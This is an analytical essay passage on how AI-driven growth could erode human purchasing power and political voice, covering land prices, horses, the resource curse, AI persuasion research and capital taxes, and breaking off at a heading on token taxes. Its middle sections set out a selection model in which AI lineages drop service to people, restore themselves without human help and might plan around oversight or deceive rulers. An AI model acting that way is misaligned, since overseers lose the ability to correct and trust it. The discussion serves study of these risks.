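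A shop that has sales of $500,000 a year and makes 20 cents of profit on each dollar might spend $2,000 a year on counting and transporting cash. If it refused cash, it would lose a quarter of its cash sales. When cash accounts for 18 per cent of sales, refusing it would cost the shop $4,500 in profit. At 8 per cent, the loss would be $2,000, the same as the saving. Below that share the shop would refuse cash, and people who pay in cash would go from full service to none. The law can keep the service going for longer. The research institute ERIA notes that Danish retailers must accept cash, while Swedish ones may refuse it.

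A falling share would not have mattered if the shop had been growing fast enough. With sales of $5 million, 8 per cent would be $400,000, more than four times what customers originally spent in cash, and the shop would keep accepting cash. People can therefore become a tiny part of demand without losing service if their spending stays above the cost of serving them. That is hardest when serving them requires a resource in fixed supply that AI systems also compete for.

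### Competition for land and energy

Land is the clearest example. If its supply is fixed and all buyers spend a constant fraction of their money on it, its price rises at the same rate as total spending. The table uses the earlier example, in which people's income grows by 5 per cent a year and total spending by 20 per cent, and adds manufactured goods whose price falls by 10 per cent a year. All figures start at 100.

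| Years | People's income | Price of land | Land people can buy | Manufactured goods people can buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 128 | 249 | 51 | 216 |
| 10 | 163 | 619 | 26 | 467 |
| 20 | 265 | 3,834 | 7 | 2,182 |

The amount of land that people can buy falls by 12.5 per cent a year (1.05/1.20 = 0.875), exactly as fast as their share of spending, and halves in about five years. The amount of manufactured goods they can buy depends only on their income and the price, so it is 22 times as large after twenty years. If rents rose as fast as land prices, a tenant who began by spending 30 per cent of their income on rent would need all of it for rent after nine years, no matter how far the price of manufactured goods fell.

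Scarce inputs can also make a profitable group of customers unprofitable. An AI company might spend $1 million a year adapting an agent to people, who pay it $10 million a year. If a scarce input pushes up the cost of adaptation by 20 per cent a year, while people's payments grow by 5 per cent, the cost will exceed the revenue after about 17 years. The company would then drop its human customers, even though their payments would have more than doubled.

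Energy is less scarce than land because companies can build more power stations. Its price can't stay far above the cost of new supply unless sites, materials or permits run short. Competition for land may also be milder than the table implies, since data centres don't need to be near the things people want to live near, such as good schools.

The most important assumption is that people's income grows by only 5 per cent a year. If people own the land, they receive the rising rents, and their income eventually grows by nearly 20 per cent a year too. Tenants would be squeezed either way, but people in general would be squeezed only if they owned little of the land, perhaps because they sold it early.

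Korinek and Stiglitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, reach a similar conclusion about wages. In their model, machines are perfect substitutes for workers. If companies can also produce enough of everything else that production requires, wages stay the same while labour's share of income falls to zero, so workers are no worse off in absolute terms. But if production depends on land or other natural resources, real wages fall and the owners of those resources get the gains. Even if production needs no land, workers need somewhere to live, and rich people may take the homes near the centre of a city and leave workers with longer commutes. Korinek and Stiglitz add that a tax on land rents could in principle compensate the losers.

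Land was the scarce factor in the pre-industrial world that Malthus described. In the industrial age, labour became scarce instead, and the average return to labour rose about 20-fold, according to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). Machines that could do all human work would end that scarcity, and land might become the main limit again.

However, *Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Korinek, 2018) finds that although unproductive machines compete with people for resources, more productive ones allow the economy to support more people and more machines. This result shows what is possible, but people benefit only if they receive some of the extra output. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, from the Darden School of Business, describes a future in which they don't, because superintelligent machines take a growing share of scarce resources and push most people below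 subsistence.

### What happened to working horses

Horses went from indispensable to mostly unwanted within fifty years. Their number in the United States grew during the age of steam, from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920, according to *You are not a horse*. *learning more from horse employment history* recounts that farming, transport and even war still depended on horses in 1910. By 1960 they were obsolete in all three, and the American horse population had fallen by 85 per cent. The economist Wassily Leontief used this decline to illustrate what technology might do to workers.

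In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) responds to readers who had cited horses against his claim that advanced AI will not make human labour worthless. Economists often reply to fears about automation that everyone has a comparative advantage in something, meaning work at which they are least bad compared with the alternative. Horses must have had one too. But comparative advantage guarantees only that a worker is worth hiring at some price, which may not cover the worker's food. If a horse did ploughing worth $100 a year and ate $80 of feed, a farmer would keep it. If tractors reduced the value of the same ploughing to $60, the horse would still be useful, but the farmer would lose $20 a year by keeping it.

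Horses also competed with people for land. *Reshaping the Landscape*, a study of the tractor, estimates that in 1944 American farmers saved roughly 1.1 billion hours of work because they no longer had to raise as much feed for horses and mules. They could also use a sizable part of their land for something else. Demand for hay to feed horses had depended on people's demand for the horses' work, so it fell as tractors took over that work.

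Unlike horses, people can own property. Someone whose labour was no longer needed could keep buying food for as long as income from land or shares covered the price, and farmers would still have reason to grow it. The comparison with horses therefore fits a person who lives on wages alone much better than one who owns land or shares. According to *The Decline and Fall of the Horse*, the horses that remained were a luxury for wealthy enthusiasts and hobbyists. People with no useful work and no property would similarly depend on what others were willing to spend on them, though unlike horses they can vote and organise.

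### A model of when AI helps people

Even people with money may not get much help from AI systems if helping them slows an AI lineage's growth. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, preprint, November 2026) works out when selection would still favour helpfulness. The paper calls an AI system aligned when it performs a service for people that slows its lineage's growth, whatever its goals are.

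The basic unit of the model is a copy of an AI system, defined as a fixed amount of computing power. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting between three months and a year. In each generation, every copy either puts all its resources into creating more copies (self-directed) or gives up a fraction *c* of them to help people (aligned). A lineage consists of many copies that inherit the same policy, which fixes the share of them that are aligned.

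Each generation also has a probability *p* of a shock that hits the entire lineage, such as a flaw in the shared weights or a power failure. Copies then need someone to restore them. People restore an aligned copy with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. The targeting accuracy *s* is 1 if people never make mistakes and 0.5 if they do no better than chance.

Helping people works as insurance against shocks. In the simplest case, people restore every aligned copy and no others, and copies can't restore themselves. The table shows the size of lineages after nine normal generations and one shock, when *c* is 0.2. Sizes are relative to the lineage with half of its copies aligned, which is set to 100.

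| Share of copies that help people | Size of the lineage |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 25% | 81 |
| 50% | 100 |
| 75% | 90 |
| All | 69 |

A lineage that never helps people grows fastest in normal times, but the first shock wipes it out. A lineage in which every copy helps people survives the shock intact but grows slowly otherwise. A mixed lineage, in which only some copies help people, does best, even though no copy has planned for a disaster or cares what happens to people.

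In the general case, people can make mistakes and AI systems can partly restore themselves. Let *h*~H~ be the number of copies that people's help adds for each copy they restore, and *h*~A~ the number that each copy can restore without human help. Let *r* = 2*s* − 1, which is how much likelier people are to restore an aligned copy than a self-directed one. If people help only after shocks and *s* is above 0.5, selection favours an aligned share of

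*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*h*~A~/*h*~H~)/*r*

A negative result means that selection favours no alignment, and a result above 1 means that it favours full alignment. The first term is the value of the insurance, which rises with the frequency of shocks and falls with the cost of helping. The second is how much selection for alignment weakens because people mistakenly restore copies that didn't help them. The third lowers the result to account for the lineage's ability to restore itself, since a lineage with its own backups needs human goodwill less.

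If *p* is 0.1, *c* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.95, the two terms are 0.5 and 0.05, so a lineage that can't restore itself ends up 45 per cent aligned. If it can restore itself 0.3 times as well as people can, the aligned share is 15 per cent. At 0.45 times, the share falls to zero, even though people can still restore more than twice as many copies as the lineage can.

Mistakes by people have a similar effect. For a lineage that can't restore itself, the aligned share falls from 45 per cent when people are right 95 per cent of the time to 31 per cent when they are right 85 per cent of the time. It reaches zero when they are right about 74 per cent of the time, which is still much better than guessing.

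AI systems could depend on people completely and still gain no competitive advantage by helping them. Suppose one lineage improves public health, and the healthier engineers repair every lineage's servers equally well. Its rivals get the same repairs without spending resources on health care, so they outgrow it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions have served people partly because they needed them. Among competing AI lineages, that need would favor serving people only if the lineage that helped got more in return than the others.

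### When falling rewards cause a collapse

People support AI systems mostly by paying for them in ordinary times, rather than by rescuing them after disasters. Lo and Zhao represent this support by a reward *B*, measured as a fraction of the new copies that a self-directed copy can finance for itself. Full alignment is certain to win if *rB* ≥ *c*, meaning that the extra reward for helping covers its cost. This condition requires *B* to be at least 0.22 in the example, 0.40 at 75 per cent accuracy and 1 at 60 per cent. At *B* = 1, people would have to match everything that the AI system earned by itself.

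Smaller rewards can be enough if a lineage also needs people after shocks. As long as *rB* is below *c*, rewards change the first term of the formula to *p*(1 + (1 − *s*)*B*)/(*c* − *rB*) and leave the other two unchanged. The next table applies this to the same example. The first column gives the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a multiple of people's ability to restore it.

| Self-restoration | Aligned share without rewards | Reward below which it is zero | Reward at which it reaches 100% |
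|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | none | 0.116 |
| 0.45 | 0% | 0 | 0.148 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.116 | 0.168 |
| 10 | 0% | 0.211 | 0.212 |

In this model, whether service to people shrinks gradually or collapses depends on how well AI can recover without them. If a lineage needs people to recover from every shock, its alignment falls gradually as the rewards shrink, and some remains even when the rewards stop. But a lineage that can restore itself ten times as well as people can goes from fully aligned to not aligned at all when the reward falls by half a per cent.

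A fall in the human share of spending could push rewards below such a threshold. If self-restoration equals people's ability, alignment disappears when the reward falls from 0.168 to 0.116. The reward would fall that far if people's total spending stayed the same but was spread over 45 per cent more copies, even if nobody became poorer.

### How AI growth and human free-riding weaken the incentive

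Lo and Zhao study this kind of dilution for restoration. People have a limited number of engineers and spare computers, so the help available for each copy shrinks as the number of copies grows. In their example, if a lineage can at first restore itself a tenth as well as people can, selection favours an aligned share of 35 per cent. When there are three times as many copies, people's help per copy falls to a third, and the aligned share falls to 15 per cent. At four and a half times as many copies, the share reaches zero, even though the AI technology has not improved and people judge as accurately as before.

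The outcome then depends on whether AI could keep growing without human help. If it could, Lo and Zhao prove that the number of copies eventually grows so large that alignment never returns. Otherwise, shocks keep reducing the number of copies, and alignment can return each time because there is more human help for each surviving copy.

A lineage can also invest in its own backups. Lo and Zhao find that selection then favours whichever protection, alignment or backups, restores more copies for the same resources. As backups come to need fewer resources, alignment stays at the same level until the two are equally effective, then drops to zero at once.

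Accurate targeting is difficult to sustain because it is a public good: people benefit from it whether or not they contribute. Someone who spends an evening checking whether an agent gave honest advice helps honest agents succeed slightly more, which benefits everyone, but only that person gives up the time. Lo and Zhao divide people into careful ones, who make the effort to target accurately, and indiscriminate ones, who help AI systems at random. If both groups benefit equally from alignment, the careful people gradually disappear from the population, and alignment disappears with them.

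Careful people can persist if they keep some of the benefit for themselves, for instance by choosing better agents for their own use. But in the example, if careful people are right 95 per cent of the time and everyone else guesses, more than 53 per cent of people must be careful before selection favours any alignment. Below that level, one more careful person gains nothing from the effort.

This part of the model assumes that carefulness spreads through human population growth over generations, but people can change their habits in a week or share the cost of paying a specialist to test agents for them. The model also weights everyone equally, whereas in a market one careless buyer with a billion dollars could cancel out the effect of thousands of careful ones.

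### Enough help to survive

Selection could favour some alignment but not enough to keep people alive. Lo and Zhao assume that the human population would grow on its own, that aligned activity makes it grow faster and that self-directed activity makes it grow more slowly or shrink. Both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If there is no limit to this increase, people survive only if the aligned share is above

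harm/(harm + benefit)

where harm and benefit are the effects of the same amount of self-directed and aligned activity. If the two are equally strong, more than half of the copies must be aligned, and 45 per cent is too little. If the benefit is twice the harm, anything above a third is enough, so people survive at 45 per cent but not at 15 per cent.

The outcome can also depend on chance. In one set of 1,000 simulations, Lo and Zhao let people's ability to restore AI grow with the human population. The losses from shocks and helping were the same as in the example, but targeting was 98 per cent accurate, AI could partly restore itself, and people needed an aligned share of 32 per cent. The aligned share reached that level within ten human generations in 52 per cent of the runs. Frequent early shocks were good for people because they slowed the growth of AI while the human population was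 still increasing. People flourished in a run with five shocks in the first human generation, but declined towards zero in a run with one.

In the model, AI that can't restore itself at all can't drive people to extinction. As the human population falls, fewer people are left to restore AI after shocks, so the AI population collapses too and people recover.

Lo and Zhao tested how often selection would favour enough alignment by drawing 400,000 combinations of parameters from ranges they considered plausible. When people supplied no rewards and AI could not restore itself, the aligned share was high enough in only 2.4 per cent of the draws. With a reward of 0.20, it was high enough in 36.4 per cent. Lo and Zhao stress that these percentages are not probabilities of survival, because nobody knows the real parameter values. The difference still suggests that ordinary payments could matter much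 more than rescue after disasters.

Lo and Zhao also conclude that direct human control can establish alignment but can't guarantee that it will last.

### Doubts about the model

Some of the gradual results depend on copies of the same system choosing independently whether to help people. Copies with identical weights and similar instructions may well behave alike. If all of them do the same thing in each generation, a lineage can't hedge by having only some copies help, and selection favours either full alignment or none. In the example, selection then favours full alignment only if the lineage can restore itself less than about 0.09 times as well as people can. When copies choose independently, the threshold for some alignment is 0.45.

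Selection in the model can also be very slow. Lo and Zhao simulated three populations that started out mostly aligned, and these typically took between 12 and 45 human generations, or at least three centuries, to get close to the share that selection favoured. Developers who noticed that an agent was losing customers could retrain it in weeks, and a government could change the rules long before selection had taken full effect.

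The model leaves out such foresight. In it, people can't anticipate a dangerous threshold and pay more to stay above it, and AI systems can't work out that helping people would be useful later. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that more capable systems might plan around selection or influence the institutions that judge them. Foresight could therefore make people safer or less safe.

Each lineage also has a fixed probability of helping, whereas real agents can adjust their behaviour to the customer. An agent that helped whoever paid, whether a person or an AI system, would do better than one that helped everyone at a constant rate, and it could keep serving people after they became a minority. This makes collapse less likely for people with money, but it doesn't help those without any, who would be in the same position as patients with neglected diseases.

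The danger to human survival comes largely from Lo and Zhao's assumption that self-directed AI activity harms people. They don't derive the harm from competition for land, pollution or anything else. If AI systems pursued their own projects without affecting people, the human population would keep growing even if no copy were aligned. The assumption is more plausible when AI systems and people need the same scarce inputs, but the model has no prices or property, so an AI system can't buy up farmland and a human landowner can't refuse to sell.

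Finally, the model treats helping people as an extra expense, separate from the work its self-directed copies do to earn revenue and finance more copies. Today most of the revenue agents earn comes from people, usually for doing something those people want. A booking agent that stopped finding hotels would save some computing power but lose its customers. The model fits better where customers can't tell whether they are getting what they paid for, such as when they pay for honest financial advice.

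## Would voters still shape AI agents once states no longer depend on human work?

People's influence on AI agents as voters could outlast their influence as customers, because a vote counts the same when the voter's income falls. Voters act through governments, whose regulators can test an AI financial adviser and ban it even if its customers never find out that it steered them into bad investments.

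### How laws decide which agents spread

Liability can change which of two agents is more profitable. Suppose a careless agent earns its developer $10 a task and a careful one earns $8. The careless agent makes a $2,000 mistake in one task out of 100, and the careful agent in one out of 1,000. If customers bear the losses and can't tell the agents apart, the careless one spreads because it earns more. If the developer has to pay, mistakes cost an average of $20 a task for the careless agent and $2 for the careful one. The careless agent then loses $10 a task, while the careful one still earns $6.

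Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task), and to fine a developer that refuses. A new EU directive on product liability covers software, including AI, that goes on sale after 9 December 2026. Once member states have written it into national law, people can claim compensation for injuries and damaged property without proving that the developer was careless.

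Governments also select agents by buying them. In July 2025 President Trump ordered American federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Governments in rich countries spend around 13 per cent of GDP on public purchases, so a developer may change the model it sells to everyone to meet a government's standards, rather than maintain a separate version.

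Voters influence most of these decisions only indirectly. Europeans elect a parliament and national governments, which choose the commissioners, whose staff examine the models. A voter who dislikes how an agent treats hospital patients can't vote on that alone, because the parties also disagree about pensions and immigration.

### Why governments have needed their citizens

Votes may also have mattered so much only because governments needed voters for other reasons. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have depended on people to pay taxes, run the administration and fight. Governments had to build schools to get skilled workers, and they had a reason to grant soldiers political rights if they wanted them to fight willingly. In 1971, for example, the United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 after campaigners argued that men old enough to be drafted for the Vietnam War were old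 enough to vote.

If AI systems did most of the work, most tax revenue would come from the profits they generated. Educating citizens would then add little revenue, and a general strike would hardly reduce it. AI could also replace soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on protesters or stand aside while protesters overthrow the government. With good enough surveillance, a government might stop a protest before it began. Even politicians who wanted to listen to voters might rely on AI systems to draft laws and explain existing ones.

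Kulveit and colleagues don't think sharing out the profits would solve this problem. If people lived on payments from the state, the state would have power over their income just when it no longer needed anything from them. Some writers call the predicted result the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, which is the harm that natural resources can do to a country's politics and economy.

*The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita, Smith, Siverson and Morrow, 2003) gives a more precise account of whom governments serve. It calls everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader the selectorate. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. It may be nearly half the voters in a democracy, or a few hundred generals and officials in a dictatorship.

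Suppose a ruler has $100 million to spend on keeping the coalition's support, and can either give its members cash or build clinics worth $50 to each of the country's 10 million people. Members of a coalition of 1,000 would get $100,000 each and would prefer the cash, while members of a coalition of 4 million would get only $25 each and would prefer the clinics. The ruler would build clinics only if the coalition had more than 2 million members.

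On this theory, AI would do the most immediate damage in dictatorships, where replacing soldiers and officials with machines would shrink the coalition that the ruler has to satisfy. In a democracy, electoral law largely determines the size of the coalition, so the coalition doesn't shrink when voters lose their jobs. But a leader could more easily rig or abolish elections if doing so no longer required the cooperation of thousands of soldiers and officials.

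### What oil has done to governments

Countries with oil offer some evidence about what AI might do, because oil brings governments a lot of money and requires little work from most citizens. A government that doesn't need to tax people doesn't have to bargain with them, and it can use the oil money to buy off or repress its opponents.

*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviews hundreds of studies and finds strong evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments stay in power. Between 1960 and 2008, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico made a successful transition to democracy. Other minerals had no consistent effect of this kind.

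Correlations like this could mislead if countries with oil were undemocratic for other reasons. To avoid this problem, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed individual countries over time, using data from as far back as 1800. It found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources, and many of its results suggested that resources helped democracy.

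In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) used the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. No country produced economically significant amounts of oil before 1918, and for decades afterwards a few international companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. In the 1970s governments nationalised the industry or renegotiated its contracts. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil production became democratic at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. Lall reanalysed the data with a different method for filling in missing values and also found that oil had hindered democracy only after the nationalisations.

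This timing suggests that oil harms democracy mainly when the money goes to the government. AI profits might therefore have a different effect if they stayed with private companies, at least until those companies could influence the government as strongly as a national oil company can.

If oil money keeps citizens weak, they should gain power when it runs out. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) tested this on 36 countries whose production had peaked and then fallen for at least a decade. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their scores on an index of democracy had risen by about 9 percentage points relative to the trend among oil producers. Protests for democracy became more common, and elections became more competitive. The study can't rule out other causes, and even after their peaks these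 countries remained much less democratic than those without oil. But its results fit the theory well. If AI revenue has the same effect as oil money, citizens might not regain power this way, because AI revenue need not run out.

Scholars still disagree about much of this. Smith and Waldner point out in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that researchers have not always defined and measured the political resource curse in the same way.

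### Norway, Alaska and Equatorial Guinea

Oil seems to do much less harm to countries that are already democratic. Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014), in *The Political Resource Curse*, analysed 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. Dependence on natural resources made autocracies less likely to become democracies but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived.

When Norway discovered oil in 1969, it had been a stable democracy for over sixty years, with honest officials and a press that monitored them. It put much of the oil money into a public fund that is now worth over $300,000 per person. Alaska also had an elected government and independent courts before its oil boom. The state abolished its income tax in 1980 and lived mainly on oil revenue for decades, but its elections stayed competitive. In 2016 the governor halved the yearly payment that residents receive from the state's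 oil fund. He withdrew from the next election while far behind in the polls, and a candidate who had promised full payments won, but the legislature did not return to the old formula. Alaskans could also rely on federal courts and move to another state, protections that citizens of an independent country would not have.

Equatorial Guinea had nothing comparable when its oil boom began in the 1990s. Teodoro Obiang had ruled since a coup in 1979, and his small entourage took control of the money. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog compare the country with Oman, another autocracy with a similar resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

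Oman is therefore a poor example of how oil states neglect their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) lists it among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, and argues that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after people. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference between oil states to the threat of revolt, which gives some autocrats a reason to spend money on the public. Oman's sultan was fighting a rebellion in the south when he began expanding public services. AI could remove this reason too if it made rebellion hopeless.

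Qatar is far more generous to its citizens than to the foreigners who hold over nine-tenths of its jobs, which doesn't fit the idea that states look after the people whose work they need. The ruling family may want its citizens' loyalty more than their labour. But unlike voters in a democracy, these citizens have very little say in how the country is run, even though they are treated well.

### Could existing democracies keep their rules?

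The record of oil-rich democracies and the treatment of pensioners both give some reason to think that voters could keep their influence after the state stopped needing their work. Most pensioners no longer work and none will be drafted, but democracies spend a huge amount on them, and politicians who suggest cutting pensions often regret it. If voters had influence only while the state needed their work, governments would have stopped supporting pensioners long ago.

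These precedents are limited because every democracy so far has needed its people's work. Norway still taxes wages, and human soldiers guard its borders. Pensioners vote alongside their working children, who expect to retire one day and would be furious if a government stopped paying pensions. A country whose voters had all stopped working would be in a new position, even if each lived much as a pensioner does now.

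Wiens and colleagues also classify each country as either a democracy or an autocracy. That works for counting transitions, but it can't detect decline in a country that keeps its elections while its courts lose their independence and its ministers approve whatever their AI advisers recommend. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of decline, in which people keep voting but the result matters less each time. According to Ross, some other studies find that oil makes democracies more stable, some find no such benefit, and a few suggest that the effect depends on a country's wealth and institutions.

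Countries with strong institutions would probably have time to respond, because a parliament would not immediately lose its legal powers when AI profits exceeded wages. It could require human officers to approve the use of force, or ban the government from using AI to monitor its opponents. Such rules would be easiest to pass while the state still needed people to work and fight. Competition between states would make the rules harder to keep, since a government that waited for human approval might lose a war to one that didn't.

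### Power for a few people

If ordinary citizens lost their influence, it would be more likely to pass to a small group of people, at least at first, than to AI systems acting for themselves. In oil states, the winners have always been rulers, their families or their parties. A president with obedient AI police would not need to persuade human officers to arrest the opposition. This requires only that AI systems follow orders, which developers are already trying to make them do. Humans would all lose power only if the president also lost control of the AI.

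People would still decide which agents spread in such a state, but it might be a few hundred people instead of millions. They would increase funding for agents that detected disloyal officials or kept the public calm, but not for agents that helped citizens challenge the government.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge the risk of concentrated power but think the few who hold it might lose control as well. Rulers would depend on AI systems for information about their own country, and those who insisted on checking every decision would fall behind rival states. A small ruling group might also be easier for an AI system to deceive or replace than a large government with many independent officials. But rulers would lose control in this way only if AI systems pursued their own goals or those of the institution they serve. Oil has no goals, so the evidence from oil states has no bearing on whether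 this would happen.

### AI that can persuade voters

Voters can select good agents only if they can judge which laws would help them, and AI systems have become very good at influencing people's opinions about policy. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain discussed political issues by text with either an AI system or a human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. They were not told whether their partner was human.

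The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. On average, they moved people's agreement 8.3 points further than a chat about a non-political topic did. AI systems moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. About 48 per cent of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to different groups of human persuaders.

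The advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI can provide. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems wrote nearly 300 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the debaters, who had by then spent another eight hours practising against it and studying its methods. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. El and Zou's finding that models trained to win simulated votes make more false claims is therefore more worrying, since real voters might not notice them either.

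In a follow-up five to ten months later, the effect of talking to AI on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A persuader who wanted to influence an election would therefore do best to reach people shortly before it, or to reach them repeatedly, which takes an AI system very little effort.

We can't convert these points into votes. The study measured agreement with policies, and it may be much harder to change which party people support. The participants were paid, whereas most voters would not spend 14 minutes discussing rail policy with a stranger. If rival campaigns used equally good AI, their efforts might also largely cancel out. A small charity or a group of citizens could use the same tools against a richer opponent.

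Unlike campaigns, AI developers don't need to seek out voters, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could also influence a debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access to the models.

This matters most when voters decide how to regulate AI. The developer of the careless agent would gain $20 a task if voters abolished its liability, and could spend some of that to persuade them. Its customers would lose the same amount in total, but the loss would be spread over so many people that few would campaign against the change. If the developer succeeded, the law would stop selecting for careful agents and the careless one would spread again, even though everyone could still vote.

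## What would keep purchasing power in human hands?

Voters who kept their influence could use it to keep wealth in human hands by taxing AI-held wealth, giving the public a stake in AI companies or forbidding AI systems to own anything. A useful test of these measures is whether they would maintain the human share of wealth even if AI-held wealth would otherwise grow faster than human wealth.

Suppose a government takes a fraction *t* of all AI-held wealth every year and gives it to people, who save it. If AI-held wealth would otherwise grow faster than human wealth by *d* a year, the human share *h* changes by (1 − *h*)(*t* − *dh*) a year. As long as *t* is less than *d*, the share settles at *t*/*d*. With a gap of 5 points and a transfer of 2 per cent, it settles at 40 per cent. People then own 40 units out of 100 and AI systems own 60, so the transfer is 1.2 units a year. This slows the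 growth of AI-held wealth by 2 points and speeds up the growth of human wealth by 3, which cancels the gap.

| Growth gap | Human share with a 1% transfer | 2% | 4% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 20% | 40% | 80% | tends to 100% |
| 10 points | 10% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 20 points | 5% | 10% | 20% | 25% |

The human share settles slowly. With a gap of 5 points and a transfer of 2 per cent, it would take about 190 years to fall from 99 per cent to half, compared with 92 years without the transfer.

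If people instead spent a 2 per cent transfer at once, it would only narrow the gap from 5 points to 3, and their share of wealth would still shrink towards zero. But they would have an income for as long as the government kept paying. If AI-held wealth earned 10 per cent a year, that income would be a fifth of the earnings.

AI systems own almost nothing today, so at first these measures would mostly move money between people. A measure can therefore help most people without raising the human share of the economy, or protect that share even while most people own nothing.

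### A tax on capital

Trammell and Patel think that a high, progressive tax on capital, preferably worldwide, would be essentially the only way to limit inequality after full automation. Such a tax could also keep purchasing power in human hands. Even a flat tax on everyone's wealth would support the human share as much as a tax on AI-held wealth alone, if people received and saved all the revenue, because whatever people paid would come back to people. A progressive tax would also spread wealth among them, so it could protect most people's purchasing power as well as the human total.

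Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need to let people keep large incomes to encourage hard work. But they accept that the tax would slow growth more than it does today, because an automated economy grows faster the more its owners save.

Albrecht objects that, while wages still matter, workers would bear much of the cost of a tax on capital income. Suppose savers insist on earning 3 per cent after tax. If a government takes 40 per cent of the return, an investment has to earn 5 per cent before tax, so nobody builds a factory that would earn 4 per cent. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, and their wages fall. A worldwide agreement would stop owners from moving capital abroad, but they could still save less. In the standard model, the revenue from a small tax would roughly cover the lost wages, while a large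 tax would cost workers more in wages than it raised.

A greater danger to the human share is that people and AI systems might react differently to the tax. If people responded by saving less while AI systems kept reinvesting everything, the growth gap would widen. A tax that fell mainly on AI-held wealth would avoid this, if the government could identify that wealth.

Albrecht mentions taxes on consumption or land as alternatives. A consumption tax doesn't penalise saving, but an AI owner that never spent anything on itself would never pay it. A land tax doesn't reduce the amount of land, but Trammell and Patel note that natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income. If a government tried to take more than that, nobody would want to own those resources. Trammell and Patel also favour taxing large inheritances, which discourages saving less than other taxes on capital do. That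 would help spread human wealth, but an AI system doesn't have to die, so it may never leave an inheritance.

Another of their suggestions is a minimum spending rate. American law already requires charitable foundations to spend about 5 per cent of their assets each year, partly to stop them from growing too large. Applying such a rule to AI owners would slow the fall in the human share, but it would not give people any income if the owners spent the money on themselves.

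Norway and Switzerland have taxed personal wealth for over a century. Norway's top rate is about 1 per cent. A tax at that rate would hold the human share at only 20 per cent if the gap were 5 percentage points.

### Capital flight and competition between countries

In November 2026 Californians rejected a one-time 5 per cent tax on billionaires' wealth by 52.8 per cent to 47.2, according to CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026). Some billionaires had already left the state. CBS News cites a Stanford study which found that these departures had put $540 billion, or 30 per cent of the state's billionaire wealth, out of the tax's reach. The study also found that the tax might raise $30 billion instead of the $100 billion its supporters expected. The departures can't explain the whole difference, since losing 30 per cent of the wealth would still leave $70 billion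 in revenue.

The tax's supporters raised $33.5 million. WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* reports that an opposing committee raised more than $333 million. California's voters also narrowly approved a ban on future state taxes on financial assets, but they extended a tax on high incomes, and Washington's voters upheld a 9.9 per cent tax on household income above $1 million. The result may therefore reflect voters' views on taxing assets, and the effect of campaign money, more than their views on taxing the rich.

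A one-time tax would do little if AI-held wealth kept growing faster than human-held wealth. If people and AI systems each owned half of all wealth and the growth gap was 5 percentage points a year, a single transfer of 5 per cent of AI-held wealth to people would delay the decline in the human share by about two years.

Trammell and Patel expect automation to make capital flight easier. If an investor has equal capital in two countries and one raises its tax, the investor can leave the old factories where they are and build all the new ones in the other country. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, the investor's capital there doubles in around a decade. If it earns 100 per cent, this takes at most a year. Automated factories also don't need local workers, so they could go almost anywhere, perhaps even to international waters or space.

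Governments can punish tax havens today because the havens' own economies are small. In 2010 the United States passed a law threatening foreign banks with a 30 per cent tax on payments from America, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. In an automated world, the country that attracted the most capital might outgrow all the others combined, and the others could not threaten it. Selection would then work on countries too, since a growing share of the world's AI capital would be under the governments that taxed it least.

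This is a good argument for countries to tax capital jointly, but it doesn't show that every country that taxes AI capital falls behind. If a government takes 2 per cent of the country's capital each year and its citizens spend all the proceeds, the country will have half as much capital as an untaxed rival after about 34 years. If the citizens invest the proceeds at home, the country need not fall behind, because the capital has only changed owners. The tax does rapid damage mainly when it causes owners to leave or stop saving.

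### Token taxes

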